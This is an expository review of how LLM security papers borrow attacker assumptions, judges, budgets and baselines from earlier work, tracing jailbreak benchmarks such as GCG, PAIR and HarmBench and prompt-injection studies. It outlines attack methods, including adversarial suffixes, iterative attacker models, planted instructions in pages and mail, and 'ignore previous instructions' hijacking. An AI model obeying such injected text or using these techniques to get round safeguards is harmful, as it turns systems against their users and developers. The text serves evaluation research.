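# How LLM security papers inherit their attacker assumptions from earlier papers

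## Threat models, baselines and citation chains

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to text. LLMs run chatbots, search tools and agents, which can take actions such as reading mail or editing files. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests. People who want the refused material, or who want to turn somebody else's agent against its owner, look for inputs that defeat this training. LLM security research studies such inputs and the defences against them. The main result of a paper is usually the percentage of requests on which an attack worked, or on which it still worked against a defence.

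The percentage depends on what researchers assume about the attacker. An attacker who has only one try, little computing power and no knowledge of the defence will often fail where a patient, informed and well-funded one succeeds. A threat model states these assumptions. Many researchers take theirs from an earlier paper without arguing for it afresh, often together with a dataset, code or an older attack that serves as a baseline (the existing method against which they compare a new one). Researchers disagree about how much harm these inherited threat models do.

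### The attacker in four fields, and the judge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that a defence makes no testable claim unless its threat model is written down. Without one, either no attack counts as breaking the defence or every attack does, including altering the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

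An attacker's "capabilities" include both what the attacker may do and how much of it they can do. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) treats budget as a separate constraint, such as a maximum number of queries to the victim model. This separation matters a good deal for LLMs, so a usable description of the attacker has four fields: goal, knowledge and access, permitted actions, and budget.

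Attackers' goals differ most between the two main families of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants it in data the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, say that indirect injection is possible because LLMs receive data and instructions through the same channel. They add that a third party carries out the attack, often against the model's own user.

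The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not settled. In a blog post titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Willison objected that an earlier edition of the NIST document wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attacker overrides. A jailbreak overrides the model designer's wishes, and a prompt injection overrides the user's. This distinction is more useful here because the attacker's permitted actions follow from it. A jailbreaker needs to send the model messages, while an indirect prompt injector needs to control a document or page that the system will fetch and may never message the model directly.

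Papers usually classify an attacker's knowledge and access as white-box or black-box. White-box access means the weights and gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change to the input would change the output), while black-box access means inputs and outputs only. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, according to whether the attacker sees the model's scores for possible next words or just the finished text. Papers also use "black-box" for attackers who know very different things. Suciu and colleagues found one earlier paper whose "black-box" attacker knew every feature that a classifier relied on and another whose "black-box" attacker knew only the raw data. Definitions continued to vary despite older schemes such as the perfect-, limited- and zero-knowledge attackers in Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017). For agents, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks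 in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates an attacker who knows the exact task the user will set, down to file names and addresses, from one who must write a single injection that works across many tasks.

None of this yields a percentage until somebody decides what counts as success. That decision falls to the judge, which may be a rule, a person or another model. The judge is no part of the attacker, but it fixes the reported figure as firmly as the other four choices do. The figure itself is the attack success rate (ASR). In the common version, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out, the tester collects up to K responses for each of n harmful requests, and

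ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge passes) / n.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the metric counts the goals an attacker achieved, whether each took one attempt or hundreds.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate, as one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments shows. They tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. A keyword judge, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). An LLM judge, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 4 (2.7%). This disagreement alone does not prove either judge wrong. But when the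 researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

A judge can also distort a comparison between two systems when it is equally accurate on both. If α is the true success rate, a judge that recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures will on average report a rate of TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures on the first system, but recognises 76% of successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures on the second. The reported rates are then 0.60 and 0.46, and a reader would conclude that the second system is safer.

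### An attacker who knows the defence

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography that listed six requirements for a cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

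Any secret may leak, and a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design, so a sound system has few secrets, all of them easy to change. Carlini and colleagues apply this reasoning to machine learning, where a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

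Kerckhoffs's principle applies to black-box attackers too, since an attacker without access to a model's weights may still know which defence protects it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* accordingly assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the agent's prompt templates and tools. The principle is a rule for testing, not a prediction about real attackers, many of whom know very little. It is useful because a defence that withstands an informed attacker will also withstand an ignorant one, while the reverse does not follow.

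An attacker who knows the defence will adjust to it, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against that particular defence. A static attack, usually a published list of old prompts, does not change in response to the defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that running a strong published attack at its default settings is not enough either, because its inventors tuned it against earlier defences. Nasr and colleagues report results for two defences against prompt injection, one that marks the trusted text in a prompt and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, had success rates as low as 1%, while an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

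Static tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and a defence that fails one clearly doesn't work. But a fixed list of prompts can only represent an attacker who never reacts to the defence, regardless of the attacker described in the paper's "Threat model" section.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, and they cite Kerckhoffs's 1883 article for this too. But Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the attacker knows, not computing power. They support the assumption better when they explain that they want to learn whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Cryptographers would not consider a defence secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors could break it.

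### One attempt or five hundred

The effect of the budget is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 0.01 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, about 60% for 90 and about 99% for 500. Under the same attack, the same model would therefore appear nearly safe in a paper that allows one attempt and nearly defenceless in a paper that allows 500. Published comparisons sometimes give rival methods unequal budgets. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, one method was allowed 392 responses per request and the other was allowed one.

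Something similar happens with real models. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, without any jailbreak. In their main experiment, neither the keyword judge nor the LLM judge counted any successes. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, using the same words, the attack success rate rose to 100% under the keyword judge and 50% under the LLM judge.

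The formula rests on two assumptions that often fail, one of which is that attempts are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires randomness in the wording of the prompt or in the behaviour of the model or defence. A model that always returns its most likely answer will respond identically to the same text 500 times. Dependence can also favour the attacker, since someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

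The other assumption is that every request has the same probability of success per attempt, p. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead gives each request its own. If half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half p = 0, the average is still 0.01, but 500 attempts succeed on about 50% of requests rather than 99%, because no number of attempts helps with the other half. Measurements in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) level off in a similar way. Against Llama 2-7B with one of the defences compared, an attack that repeatedly makes random changes to the characters of a request succeeded on 40.7% of requests within 1,200 attempts. If all requests had shared one p, the rate would have reached about 96% by 7,200 attempts, but it was 58.0% and had barely changed since 3,600. An attempt budget therefore needs to be based on a measured curve of success rate against number of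 attempts, and a success rate reported without the number of attempts is close to uninterpretable.

### What authors do when they cite

When a paper takes its attacker, judge or budget from earlier work, the visible sign is often a citation in the methods section. *Shortcut citations in the methods section* (Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues, 2024) sorted the methods citations in more than 750 papers from neuroscience, biology and psychiatry by apparent purpose. Depending on the field, 31% to 54% explained how something was done, 11% to 41% gave credit or identified a tool, and 19% to 26% supplied context or a justification. More than 90% of the papers had at least one "shortcut" citation, which replaces a description to save space. When the reviewers followed the shortcuts in 15 papers, some led to sources that did not describe the method, and many led to sources that cited yet another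 source. A citation chain is a line of papers in which each cites the one before it for the same claim, method or assumption.

Those percentages come from laboratory and clinical science and may not hold for LLM security. The purposes still apply, and comparison is another prominent one in machine learning. Researchers who use the same benchmark and baseline attacks as earlier papers can compare their results with the older ones.

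An inherited assumption may therefore be better justified in one paper than in another. Some authors give reasons for adopting a convention. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, excludes attackers who can fine-tune the model (train it further) or write the opening of its answer, because it aims to study failures arising from the model's own behaviour. Readers may reject that reason, but they can evaluate it because it is stated.

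Other papers follow a convention so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) assumes a black-box attacker "consistent with prior automated red-teaming work" (red-teaming is attacking a system to test it) and specifies the attacker's powers, including a finite number of attempts per request. Comparability is a good reason to report the old setting, since results that assume different attackers are hard to compare, but it doesn't justify leaving out other settings.

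Authors also adopt some conventions without comment, because the test prompts, the refusal phrases or the number of attempts came with the code. This is the only case in which the assumption is bound to be unexamined, at least in print. A citation can make it look examined. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested several defences against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, one who is unaware of the defence, only to show that some of the defences failed even against so weak an opponent. According to the guide by Carlini and colleagues, the two regret not making that purpose explicit and discourage others from citing the paper in support of such an attacker. Anyone who saw it cited that way in a later paper would take the citation for a justification, but the 2017 paper doesn't contain one. Copied assumptions are therefore hard to count, because the same reference may credit earlier work,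 justify a choice or merely replace a written description. Standvoss and colleagues warn that small changes in wording could have moved a citation from one of their categories to another.

Researchers who think LLM security tests are too often weak or misleading explain the problem in four ways. The first is that defences look strong because they are tested against borrowed attackers, with attacks that nobody adapted to the new defence. The second is that the field shares too few conventions, so differences in budget and judge are mistaken for differences between methods. The third is that the standard attacker is not the one that deployed systems face. The fourth is that weak tests come from hard technical problems and poor incentives, and that copying is more a symptom than a cause.

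## What later jailbreak papers took from the first ones

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an automated jailbreak called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and AdvBench, a list of harmful requests on which to test it. Later researchers borrowed the requests, the attack, its settings and its test of success. Several recorded what they borrowed, so we can trace individual assumptions from one paper to the next. A few well-known papers can show how this borrowing works, but not how common it is.

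### The attacker in the GCG paper

The GCG attacker wants a chatbot to attempt harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and AdvBench supplies 500 such requests. The attacker has white-box access to small open models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download. To attack closed models such as GPT-4, the attacker finds text that works on the open models and sends it to the closed ones (a transfer attack).

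The attacker may add a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) after the request but may not change the request itself. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. The search tries 512 candidate suffixes at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. Zou and colleagues list these numbers as experimental settings, not as an estimate of how much searching a real attacker could do. The older attacks in their comparison also ran for 500 steps.

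Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model makes "a reasonable attempt" at the request, and note that deciding this may take human judgment. Later researchers describe the GCG judge as a keyword judge that uses a list of refusal phrases. That list presumably comes from the released code, since the paper's definition doesn't mention one.

The number of tries also differed between targets. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed answer to each prompt. Google's PaLM-2 gave varying answers, so they checked eight and counted a success if any of them complied. Their best results, 66.0% for PaLM-2 and 46.9% for GPT-4, appear in the same table even though the attack got eight tries per prompt on PaLM-2 and one on GPT-4.

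In 2023, some of these assumptions already came from earlier papers. Zou and colleagues write that their setting "mirrors" that of earlier jailbreak research, and they credit earlier papers with the idea of getting the model to begin its reply affirmatively. Their argument about what the attacker may write is new. Earlier attacks on text classifiers had to preserve a sentence's meaning, because changing the meaning could change the correct label. But no wording should get a safe chatbot to produce harmful content, so in principle the attacker may make any change to the prompt.

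### From 256,000 queries to about twenty

Three months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) changed many of these assumptions about the attacker. In its method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), one language model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a judge's score, and revises the prompt. The attacker needs only black-box access and writes the whole prompt in ordinary language. PAIR uses at most 60 queries per request, in 20 parallel conversations of up to three attempts each. Successful attacks took between 12 and 34 queries on average, depending on the target.

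Chao, Robey and colleagues give reasons for most of these changes. White-box attacks do not run directly on closed models. No list of phrases can settle whether an answer is harmful, so they have GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 and count only a 10 as a success. They chose a limit of three attempts per conversation after a narrow test, using 30 requests on GPT-3.5, in which most successes came at the first or second attempt.

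The paper also kept much from earlier work. It took its 50 requests from AdvBench, and its first version compared its attack only with GCG. It considered two open models for the role of attacker, Llama 2 and Vicuna, because these were "prevalent in the literature". The prompt template in a later version still instructs the attacking model to aim for an affirmative opening.

The comparison that made PAIR look extremely efficient next to GCG counted two different things as queries. GCG at its default settings succeeded on 98% of the requests against Vicuna and 54% against Llama 2, with 256,000 queries each. PAIR succeeded on 100% and 10%, with an average of 12 and 34 queries. GCG's queries are calculations on the attacker's own copy of an open model, while PAIR's queries to GPT-4 are messages to a company that can log them, charge for them and close the account.

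Published figures for the computation GCG needs also differ. In a later version of the PAIR paper, Chao, Robey and colleagues give the same success rates for GCG but list 5,120 queries per success instead of 256,000. The new figure is exactly one fiftieth of the old one, and the test used 50 requests, so they probably changed how they counted queries rather than how they ran the attack. The larger figure fits the settings, since one suffix takes 500 steps of 512 candidates. They also reported that GCG took about 150 minutes per attack on one type of graphics processor. Other researchers later reported 20 minutes for a single GCG prompt on the same type of processor, using models of 7 billion parameters, about half the size of the Vicuna model in the PAIR tests.

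### Where the AdvBench requests went

Three papers in 2024 tried to give jailbreak research common tests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviours and ran 18 attacks on 33 models. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provided 313 requests and a new judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provided 100 requests, a judge, a public leaderboard and a downloadable archive of jailbreak prompts.

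Together with the PAIR paper, they show five ways assumptions pass from one paper to another: the dataset, the judge, the table of baselines, the default settings in released code, and the citation of another paper's threat model. Researchers can adopt some of these without the others. Two months after the preliminary release of JailbreakBench, its paper listed six papers that used its requests, two that used its archived prompts and one that used the instructions for its judge.

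The AdvBench dataset is the easiest inheritance to trace. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 of its requests themselves, then showed an uncensored language model five examples at a time and had it generate ten more in each round. The published list, which has 520 requests by later counts, is repetitive. Both the PAIR paper and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the requests ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that works on this one subject can therefore add 4.6 percentage points to its success rate, and the other 496 requests may also contain repetition.

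Souly and colleagues also found oddly worded requests, including one that implies eco-terrorists set out to damage the environment. A member of Mazeika's team spent ten minutes searching Google for an answer to each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half. A jailbreak that obtains one of those answers gives the attacker little beyond what a search engine provides.

Researchers who noticed the repetition dealt with it in different ways. For PAIR, Chao, Robey and colleagues picked 50 requests to minimise duplicates. JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and the 2023 competition that preceded it. The remaining 55% were new, and every request was checked to be distinct and answerable in text. Souly and colleagues took about 10% of their requests from AdvBench and also checked for duplicates. Other later attacks reused existing sets. According to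 a survey by Mazeika and colleagues, AutoDAN used AdvBench itself, and TAP used PAIR's 50 requests.

Mazeika and colleagues modelled the 200 "standard" behaviours in HarmBench on AdvBench and the competition data, so they kept the short, self-contained request. They also added 100 behaviours that depend on a supplied document or situation, and the same ten-minute search found answers to none of the 20 they sampled. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues did nearly the opposite, choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, because such answers are easy to grade and publishing them does no harm. The HarmBench test is closer to what a serious attacker would want, but an attacker's success is harder to judge than in StrongREJECT.

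The JailbreakBench dataset also includes part of an attack. Each entry pairs a request with an affirmative opening for the answer, the kind of target that GCG needs. The borrowed requests were sometimes easier to jailbreak than the new ones. PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the AdvBench requests and 58% of the new ones, although on GPT-4 the figures were 28% and 31%. With only 18 AdvBench requests, one success changes the rate by almost 6 percentage points, and JailbreakBench attributes most such gaps to an uneven mix of subjects.

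### Better judges and a disagreement about success

The weakest thing that later researchers took from GCG was its refusal-phrase judge, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase on a list. The later version of the PAIR paper reprints the list under a caption that states this rule backwards. The list includes ordinary apologies but also the words "illegal", "legally" and "creativity", so an answer that helps fully but mentions that the act is illegal would count as a refusal.

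Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared six judges with the resulting labels. The phrase judge agreed with the labels 56.0% of the time and counted 64.2% of the failures as successes. Souly and colleagues had five people score 1,361 answers and converted the median score for each to a scale from 0 to 1. The phrase judge's scores were too high by 0.484 on average. Its ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 correlated negatively (−0.394) with the human ranking, so it tended to place less effective attacks higher.

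Later judges did much better than phrase matching, but their exact accuracy is hard to establish. The HarmBench judge agreed with people 93.2% of the time on answers its creators had labelled, and 78.3% of the time in the JailbreakBench comparison, where it often counted harmless examples as successful jailbreaks. In each of the three papers, the judge that the team had built or adopted scored highest on the team's own data, sometimes narrowly. The evidence against phrase matching is stronger because all three teams found it unreliable.

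PAIR introduced another problem by using the same GPT-4 judge to guide its search and to score the final result. The search can therefore find answers that the judge scores highly but that aren't harmful. HarmBench identified this problem in PAIR and TAP, forbade attackers to optimise against its test judge, and supplied a separate judge for use during the search. JailbreakBench adopted a similar rule.

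The judges also embody different ideas of success. Mazeika and colleagues kept the standard in the text of the GCG paper, under which an attempt is enough. Computer code with errors still counts, because they want to measure whether the model's safety training held and not how good the model is at programming. Souly and colleagues argue that an attacker wants useful information, and they score each answer as

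score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores nothing, and neither does an answer too vague and unconvincing to help anyone.

The choice between the two standards matters because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to have no safeguards. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to answer tended to worsen Dolphin's answers and lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Counting how often a model attempts an answer is therefore a fair test of whether its safeguards hold, but it exaggerates what an attacker gains today. When a benchmark comes with a judge, probably few later users deliberately choose which standard to apply. Even the StrongREJECT judge relies partly on another benchmark, since about 11,000 of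 the 15,000 answers used to train its smaller version came from HarmBench.

### Baselines and default settings

Mazeika and colleagues compared ten earlier papers on automated and manual jailbreaks and found that they tested attacks in at least nine different ways. Yet five of those papers, not counting GCG's own, used GCG as a baseline. Researchers kept the same baseline but changed the requests and the judge, so the GCG results in their tables looked more informative than they were.

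Reported success rates for GCG against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 differ widely. Zou and colleagues reported 56% when they optimised a separate suffix for each request. The PAIR paper reported 54%, HarmBench 31.8% and JailbreakBench 3%. The JailbreakBench paper suggests that its lower figures for GCG come mainly from harder requests and a stricter judge. Its own data make the first reason doubtful in this case, because GCG succeeded on just one of the 18 requests taken from AdvBench. It is also unclear whether its judge is stricter than PAIR's. In the paper's comparison, GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions agreed with the labels almost as often as the judge JailbreakBench adopted (90.3% against 90.7%) and wrongly counted slightly fewer failed attacks as successes. The two judges may still have differed on these particular answers, but the paper gives no good explanation for most of the fall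 from 54% to 3%.

An attack's default settings can change between papers. PAIR and JailbreakBench both ran GCG with its default 500 steps and 512 candidates. JailbreakBench also ran PAIR with "default" settings, but by then these had changed to 30 conversations and a different attacking model, so the maximum budget was 90 queries instead of 60. Two tables that both list "PAIR (default)" may therefore describe different attackers.

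The length of the model's answer is a default that is easy to miss. HarmBench found that changing the number of tokens a model generates could change the measured success rate by up to 30% under phrase-matching judges, so it fixed the length at 512 tokens. JailbreakBench generates 150 by default, as the PAIR experiments did, but it uses a different kind of judge, so the effect may be smaller there. All six people who wrote PAIR also worked on JailbreakBench, and two who wrote the GCG paper worked on HarmBench, so some conventions probably spread because the same people kept using them.

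Another inherited default, which descriptions of the attacker leave out, is that the model always returns its most likely answer. Mazeika and colleagues use this setting for efficiency and say they "follow prior work", citing GCG, PAIR and TAP. JailbreakBench uses it to make results reproducible. Both reasons are sensible, but the setting limits an attacker to one answer per prompt, while an ordinary user can often request another. Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated requests shows how much those extra answers can matter.

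A familiar baseline attack can shape defences as well as comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist prompts that GCG kept updating during training. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to that model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, including PAIR, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that such training may need to include several kinds of attack.

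### Citing somebody else's threat model

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as having "a clearly specified threat model". The original paper, by Mazeika and colleagues, is less definite. Its section on the threat models HarmBench supports lists attackers with no access to the target, with query access and with full access to the weights, and sets no common budget. A researcher who cites HarmBench for a threat model has therefore identified a set of requests and a judge, but still has to state the attacker's knowledge and budget.

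In the same section, Mazeika and colleagues explain that they compared only defences built into the model itself, and left out filters and other defences placed around it. They reasoned that each filter needs its own adaptive attack, whereas a ready-made set of attacks can test a model more easily. Later papers can easily omit this limit when they cite HarmBench, but anyone who runs its attacks unchanged against a new filter is using them for a purpose that Mazeika and colleagues excluded.

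JailbreakBench also sets no limit on the attacker's budget. People who submit an attack label it white-box, black-box or transfer and report its settings, but they may use suffixes of any length and any number of queries, which the leaderboard records. Attackers may not change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or write the beginning of the model's answer. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues listed these exclusions as limitations and expected to revise the rules as the field matured. StrongREJECT specifies even less about the attacker, because it defines a benchmark as a set of requests and a way of scoring the answers.

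Papers from 2026 argue for some assumptions and borrow others in much the same way. *ContextualJailbreak* borrows its black-box access, while *SoK* gives a reason for its rule against writing the opening of the model's answer, which JailbreakBench also has. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* measures the effect of the budget instead of inheriting a single number, but one of its targets is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023.

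JailbreakBench asks for results on Vicuna and Llama 2 because older targets make comparison easier, but results on these models are a poor guide to newer ones. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked against GPT-3.5 but not against GPT-4o or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they suspect that developers had trained the newer models to resist such suffixes. A defence that stops GCG on Llama 2 may therefore solve a problem that developers of newer models had already dealt with by 2024.

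## What later prompt-injection papers took from the first ones

Prompt-injection researchers reused much of the earlier attack against a new victim, whereas jailbreak researchers often tried new attacks with the same AdvBench requests. Within about three months of an influential first paper on prompt injection, the typical attacker changed from a user who abuses a developer's application to a third party who abuses the user. Researchers kept some of the old attack texts and tests of success, and later used them in tests of agents.

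### From the malicious user to the planted text

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied applications that combine a developer's instructions with whatever a user types. A grammar checker, for example, sends the model an instruction to correct a sentence, followed by the user's sentence. The attacker is the user, who types an order to ignore the earlier instructions and needs no special skill or access. In "goal hijacking" the order makes the model print a phrase the attacker chose, and in "prompt leaking" it makes the model reveal the developer's instructions. The attack mainly harms the application's developer, who may lose trade secrets or end up with a product that prints abuse.

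Perez and Ribeiro tested GPT-3 with 35 sample prompts from OpenAI's website. Goal hijacking succeeded up to 58.6% of the time when the target phrase expressed hatred of humans, and prompt leaking succeeded up to 23.6% of the time. Goal hijacking succeeded 49.3% of the time with a call to kill all humans and 70.0% with a harmless phrase, so researchers who reuse the test can get results that differ by about 20 percentage points depending on the phrase they choose.

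In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier work assumed a malicious user typing directly to the model, and they dropped that assumption. Their attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a code comment that someone else's application later reads. The application is still the target, but the harm now falls mostly on its user. In demonstrations on Bing Chat and mock applications, planted text made a chatbot coax a user into giving their real name, promote a phishing link and misreport search results. It also made an email assistant forward the malicious text to the user's contacts.

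These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but Greshake and colleagues did not report how often it succeeded. They explained that this would require measuring how often users' requests trigger the planted text in a live conversation and how convincing the chatbot remains over several replies, which they left to future work. Their prompts often worked on the first attempt. But they tested Bing Chat on local pages to avoid harming anyone, some demonstrations began with an already compromised model, and their attack on a coding assistant became much less effective inside larger programs.

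Perez and Ribeiro's test was far easier to repeat, because a program can check whether a phrase appears. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) probably reuses their test cases directly. It takes 35 cases from an earlier paper "to allow for comparability", and both that number and one of its target phrases match Perez and Ribeiro's. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) has the same pair of goals as Perez and Ribeiro's paper, illustrated with a grammar checker and nearly the same phrase. The vulnerability scanner garak still lists the hatred-of-humans test among its active probes, and according to garak's *prompt injection* guide, its detector looks for exactly the injected string. Checking for a phrase is reasonable as a quick test against a malicious user, but it reveals little about the stranger in Greshake and colleagues' paper, who wants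 to get money transferred or obtain a copy of somebody's mail.

Some later papers also described the early work as showing something it had not. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro with making a model disregard its "original safety constraints" and produce restricted output. That describes a jailbreak better than it describes Perez and Ribeiro's attacks, goal hijacking and prompt leaking, which override a developer's instructions. Jaiswal and colleagues then score 94 prompt injections and 73 jailbreaks, both by whether the model gave unsafe or restricted help. An injection that makes a hiring tool recommend an unqualified applicant would probably be scored as safe, because a recommendation is not harmful content.

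### A common test, with the attacker its attacks assumed

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, produced the first broad test suite, usually known as OpenPromptInjection. They defined an injection as a change to the data that makes an application perform the attacker's task in place of its own. If s is the application's instruction, x its data, and s′ and x′ the instruction and data of the attacker's task, the model f returns

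response = f(s + A(x, s′, x′)),

where "+" joins two texts and A is the attack's recipe for mixing the attacker's material into the data. Neither the application's instruction nor the defence appears among the inputs to A. As written, then, the formula describes an attack that responds to neither, although Liu and colleagues propose optimised attacks as future work.

"Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses" tested five attack methods and ten defences on ten models. It used seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, each serving both as the application's task and as the attacker's. All five methods add text after the genuine data. One adds only the attacker's task. Three others first add either a special character, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, or a fake answer to the application's task. The fifth, the Combined Attack, uses all of these.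 The first score measures how well the model performs the attacker's task. Because a model may obey and still do the task badly, a second score compares its answer with the one it gives when asked directly. Averaged over all models and tasks, the Combined Attack scored 0.62 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second.

The victim in Liu and colleagues' benchmark is a user, such as a hiring manager whose software reads a doctored CV. They note that such an attacker may be unable to query the application while writing the text, whereas a malicious user can query it repeatedly. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know the application's instructions or which model it uses, "since all our benchmarked prompt injection attacks consider such threat model". The benchmark thus inherited its assumptions about what the attacker knows from the attacks it tested.

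That assumption did little to weaken their own findings, because they found all ten defences insufficient even against this poorly informed attacker. They also presented their attacks as a "minimal baseline" for future defences, so a later defence that withstands them has met only a minimum standard.

Their results also show that the strongest attack in a suite may be a poor test of a given defence. Known-answer detection asks the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the data that follows. If the model doesn't return the key, the data probably contained an instruction. This defence missed between 0% and 12% of Combined Attacks, depending on the application's task. When the attacker's task was sentiment analysis, it missed 76% of the simpler "ignore earlier instructions" attacks on a grammar checker and 77% of those on a sentiment classifier. A paper that ran only the Combined Attack because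 it works best on undefended models would have greatly overrated this defence.

### One printed word as the test of success

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more knowledge. Its defence separates the developer's prompt from the data with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. The attacker knows the prompt and the application's formatting and can write anything in the data, but cannot alter the prompt. In most tests, the planted text asks the model to print the word "Hacked" and sits at the end of the data, where earlier work had found that attacks worked best. An attack succeeds if the model obeys, so the researchers read every response containing the word to exclude those that merely mentioned it.

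This test avoids most of the problems jailbreak researchers had with judges, since nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful or useful. But it measures something narrower than a real attack. An order to print an odd word is unrelated to the user's request, which may make it easier for a model or filter to spot than an instruction that fits the surrounding document.

Many later papers reused the attack that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but this attack is weak. It worked 12% of the time against an undefended Llama model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 6% for the injected request alone. A defence that reduces its success rate to zero has therefore stopped an attack that usually failed anyway. An attack that imitated the application's own formatting and supplied a fake answer worked 96% of the time against the same model.

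With StruQ in place, none of the handwritten attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks against their own defence, using markers slightly different from the ones it filters out, and the best of nine variants succeeded 1% of the time. They also adapted two automated jailbreak methods. TAP, in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. They ran GCG with the original paper's settings, including its 500 steps, so the attacker in these prompt-injection tests was limited to a number of steps that Zou and colleagues had chosen for jailbreak experiments. Chen and colleagues attribute the success of TAP and GCG to injections written separately for each application's task, whereas the handwritten attacks used the same text everywhere.

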